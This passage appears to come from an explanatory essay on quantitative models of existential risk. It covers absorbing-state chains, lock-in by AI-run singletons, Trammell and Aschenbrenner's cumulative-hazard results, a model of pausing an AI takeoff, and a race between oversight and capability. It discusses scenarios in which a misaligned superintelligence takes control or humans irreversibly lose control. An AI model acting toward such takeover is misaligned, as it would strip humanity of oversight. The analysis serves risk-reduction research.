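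| Multiplies only progress to safety by ten | 1% | 40% | 2.4% | 2.4 |

In this chain, the probability of ending in catastrophe rather than safety depends only on the ratio of the two hazard rates. Acceleration is dangerous if it raises the rate of catastrophe by a larger factor than the rate of reaching safety.

A temporary reduction in danger also achieves much less than a lasting one. Removing the 1% hazard for one year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19.2%, while halving it for the whole transition lowers the chance to 11%. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls it a mistake to focus on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period.

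### Several catastrophes at once

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* gives each kind of catastrophe its own absorbing state. It starts from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years in *The Precipice*, which include 10% for unaligned AI and 0.1% for nuclear war, and adds assumptions about how each risk changes over time. The total risk is 17.8%. Eliminating nuclear war lowers it by only 0.08 percentage points, because another catastrophe happens in some of the histories that nuclear war would have ended.

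This model has no state of lasting safety, so catastrophe is certain eventually, after about 194 years on average. A commenter objected that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the yearly risk. For example, if the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, it averages 1%, but there is a 50% chance that catastrophe never happens, whereas a known risk of 1% a year would make it certain eventually.

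*Conflicting effects of existential risk mitigation* considers extinction and suffering on an astronomical scale as competing outcomes. If work to prevent extinction leaves the yearly chance of such suffering unchanged, the suffering becomes more likely overall, because the world is exposed to the risk for longer.

### Extinction, singletons and lock-in

That essay and *The lethal reality hypothesis* both call extinction an absorbing state. Li and colleagues write of "an absorbing catastrophe". The term also fits the work of several writers who frame the idea differently.

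Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could cause the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or could drastically and permanently damage its long-term prospects. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, points out that an existential catastrophe does not require human extinction. A misaligned superintelligence might take control and keep some people alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

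Bostrom also introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. On his account, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. That ability could make it permanent, whether its rule is good or bad.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-In* how AI might make lock-in possible. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had different values, or rivals defeated them. A digital system does not age, and copies with error correction could preserve a detailed record of its goals. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the major powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim that this is technically feasible, but leave open whether anyone would do it.

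A lastingly safe future may therefore be any of many absorbing states, some much more valuable than others. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but makes the future permanently 5% worse. If the best future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the world government yields 95, while accepting the 1% risk yields an average of 99.

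### How permanent is permanent?

A regime with a 0.1% chance of ending each year lasts 1,000 years on average, longer than almost any state in history, but it is not absorbing. It has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

If lasting safety has even a small chance of failing, catastrophe becomes the only absorbing state, and the world eventually reaches it with probability 1. Suppose safety in the chain above has a 0.1% yearly chance of failing and returning the world to the transitional state. With the original hazards of 1% and 4%, catastrophe then takes 4,100 years on average. If acceleration multiplies only the hazard of catastrophe by ten, it takes 410 years.

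Someone could still treat such a regime as permanent if they care about the next few centuries, but not if they count the value of the next million years.

Definitions of lock-in usually allow for this. Under one definition in *What is lock-in?*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Similarly, *The lethal reality hypothesis* calls a highly competent singleton only "somewhat of" an absorbing state.

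The evidence that a regime could come close to permanence is thin, and extinction is a much clearer case of an absorbing state. *Weak point in "most important century"*, whose author wrote a series of essays arguing that this century could shape the very long-term future, calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Error correction addresses one known way for a regime's goals to change, but a yearly failure rate of 1 in 10 million would also require protection against failures that nobody has thought of, and no historical record is long enough to test that.

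### When total risk stays finite

The chain assumes that a state of lasting safety exists. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask what the world would need to survive without one. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) depends on the level of technology A and is never zero.

Let δ be the hazard rate and X the total risk, which is δ added up over all future time. The chance of surviving a short time dt is 1 − δdt, and multiplying these chances together gives the probability that catastrophe never happens, e^(−X). Permanent survival is therefore possible only if X is finite. As with the blow-up condition, infinitely many small contributions may or may not have a finite sum. The hazard rate starts at 1% a year in each of these examples.

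| Hazard rate after t years | Total risk X | Chance that catastrophe never happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | Infinite | 0% |
| 1/(100 + t) | Infinite | 0% |
| 100/(100 + t)² | 1 | 37% |
| Halves every 50 years | 0.72 | 49% |

A falling hazard rate is not enough to keep the long-run chance of survival above zero. If the rate is 1/(100 + t), with t in years, it drops to 0.1% a year after 900 years, but the chance of surviving that long is only 10%, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as t grows.

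Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress can't reduce the chance of survival in this model. If the world moves through every level of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each, so X halves. When the hazard rate halves every 50 years, doubling the speed raises the chance of survival from 49% to 70%. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, but a permanent one might make X finite. Stagnation is fatal because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. They also imagine a setback that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough such setbacks would presumably end in catastrophe.

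This result depends on acceleration leaving the danger per year at each level unchanged, as in the last row of the first table. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from taking each new step, such as running a dangerous experiment. In that case, taking the same steps sooner doesn't change the total risk, just as when acceleration multiplies both hazards.

They also give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)² because safety improves with time rather than with technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A takeoff that sped up AI but not institutions might resemble this case.

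### Would a richer society buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason why the hazard rate might fall. They assume the hazard rate is proportional to A^α x^β, where x is the fraction of possible consumption that society allows itself, and β is greater than α. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling A doubles the hazard rate if x stays the same. But if society also halves x, consumption stays at its original level and the hazard rate falls to half its original value.

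Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate can therefore rise and then fall, following a Kuznets curve. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the best policy makes X finite, even for a planner who cares little about the distant future. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

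The mechanism is plausible for a society that has time to notice each danger and pay to reduce it. It is less plausible in a fast takeoff, which could violate the policy model's assumptions that technology grows at a constant rate and that policy responds without delay.

### Slowing down during a takeoff

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same accounting to an AI company in a takeoff, where the catastrophe is irreversible loss of human control. Following Bostrom, Gan separates "state hazard", which accumulates each month a model of a given capability exists, from "step hazard", which accumulates with each gain in capability. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it helps mainly through the safety research done in the extra time.

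Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over an 18-month takeoff at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project that corresponds to an X of about 1.39. In one plan, the company devotes all its compute to safety research for up to a year and then repeats the original path of development. Its compute has grown in the meantime, so development needs a smaller share of it and the company can use the rest for more safety research. If that research is just productive enough to keep monthly risk below the model's limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

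The timing of a pause matters even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance by about 5 percentage points, because the extra compute shortens the later, more dangerous stages. A pause that starts in month 15 raises the chance by about 8 points, because the company spends a year with a model that is already dangerous.

These figures illustrate the model and are not measurements. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and the 75% is a judgement. The totals also cover only the period up to the end of the takeoff, so an 8% risk leaves out any catastrophe that happens later.

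### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. In the chain, this means the world can reach lasting safety. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the case for giving overwhelming priority to reducing existential risk depends on this questionable hypothesis. He also doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating.

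His argument builds on a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which he extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …, or 4. Removing all risk from this century raises it to 5. If the risk is 1% in every century, removing this century's risk raises the number from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher constant risk does not make removing this century's risk more valuable. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 8,000 to 10,000.

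Thorstad considers several reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them weak. For example, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper, he thinks settling other planets would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, the most worrying threats.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that future technology could include cheap detection of pathogens, AI systems that block harmful ones, and reliable enforcement of treaties. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Thorstad's complaint that people have largely asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, and offer their Kuznets curve as one. Thorstad criticised the model as it appeared in an earlier draft of their paper, but they believe the current version withstands his criticism.

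Another reply is that the hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely. In the example above, someone who gives it a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a constant risk of 20%, should expect to gain about 200 centuries by removing this century's risk. Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if the hypothesis is very improbable, or if there is a reason not to let small chances of enormous benefits dominate a decision. His doubts are a stronger objection to the view that lasting safety follows naturally from surviving a takeoff.

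### Catastrophe with and without a singularity

Neither a finite-time singularity nor an absorbing outcome implies the other. If the hazard rate stays at 1% a year and a growth curve reaches t* after 19 months, the chance of catastrophe before t* is only about 1.6%. Actual growth has to depart from the curve before t*, and it could then plateau while people can still change course. An asteroid could cause extinction, or a dictatorship could become permanent, without any growth in technology.

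Singularity and absorbing-state models can be connected if danger rises with capability. Suppose the hazard rate of catastrophe is proportional to software quality A, and A follows dA/dt = cA^(1+ε). If ε is at most 1, the cumulative hazard before the singularity at t* is infinite, so catastrophe is certain. If ε is greater than 1, A passes through high levels so quickly that the cumulative hazard is finite.

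This certainty comes from the later part of the curve, which few modellers believe. With GovAI's value of 0.39 for ε, a first doubling in 4.5 months and an initial hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is only about 4% by the time software has improved 512-fold. A limit on capability near that level would therefore prevent most of the modelled risk, provided the hazard rate then fell.

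### The race between oversight and capability

Whether danger rises with capability depends partly on how well people can oversee AI systems. Li and colleagues model a race in which a fixed share θ of AI researchers works on oversight, including alignment, control and monitoring, while the rest improve capability. Oversight, S, follows its own version of Jones's formula,

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) (θkA)^(λ_S),

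where c_S and k are constants, λ_S measures the returns to labour in oversight research, and β_S measures how fast that research gets harder. Let ε_S = λ_S − β_S. Capability has a singularity at t*, with growth exponent ε.

If λ_S is greater than ε, the ratio S/A eventually varies as A^((ε_S−ε)/β_S). As t approaches t*, the ratio therefore falls to zero if ε_S is less than ε and grows without limit if ε_S is greater. Changing the share θ only multiplies the ratio by a constant, so θ affects the final ratio only if ε_S equals ε.

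The end may be far off, however. Suppose ε is 0.39, λ_S is 1.2 and β_S is 1.01, so ε_S is 0.19. Late in the race, S/A then falls by about three quarters each time capability grows a thousandfold. With GovAI's λ of 1.40, raising the share θ from 10% to 30% makes S/A about five times as high at any given capability. Capability would have to grow roughly 4,000-fold to cancel this gain. The improvement in GovAI's calculation is only 512-fold, and in a takeoff of that size θ could matter more than the exponents.

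Li and colleagues likewise warn that their result does not mean fixed safety spending is useless, since a policy can still change how much time people have to intervene. They also assume that S/A measures whether oversight is adequate. Nobody has estimated λ_S or β_S, and Li and colleagues suggest measuring both.

A company could also remove the singularity by moving a growing share of AI researchers away from capability research. With GovAI's parameter values, growth becomes exponential if the diverted share reaches 47% when capability is ten times its starting level and 85% when capability is a thousand times that level.

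But oversight can fall behind even then. In one example from Li and colleagues, capability grows exponentially and the share working on oversight approaches 100%, yet oversight eventually grows only as the square root of capability, so a hundredfold rise in capability brings a tenfold rise in oversight. Li and colleagues leave open how a company should set the share over time if it does not know ε and a mistake could lead to an irreversible catastrophe.
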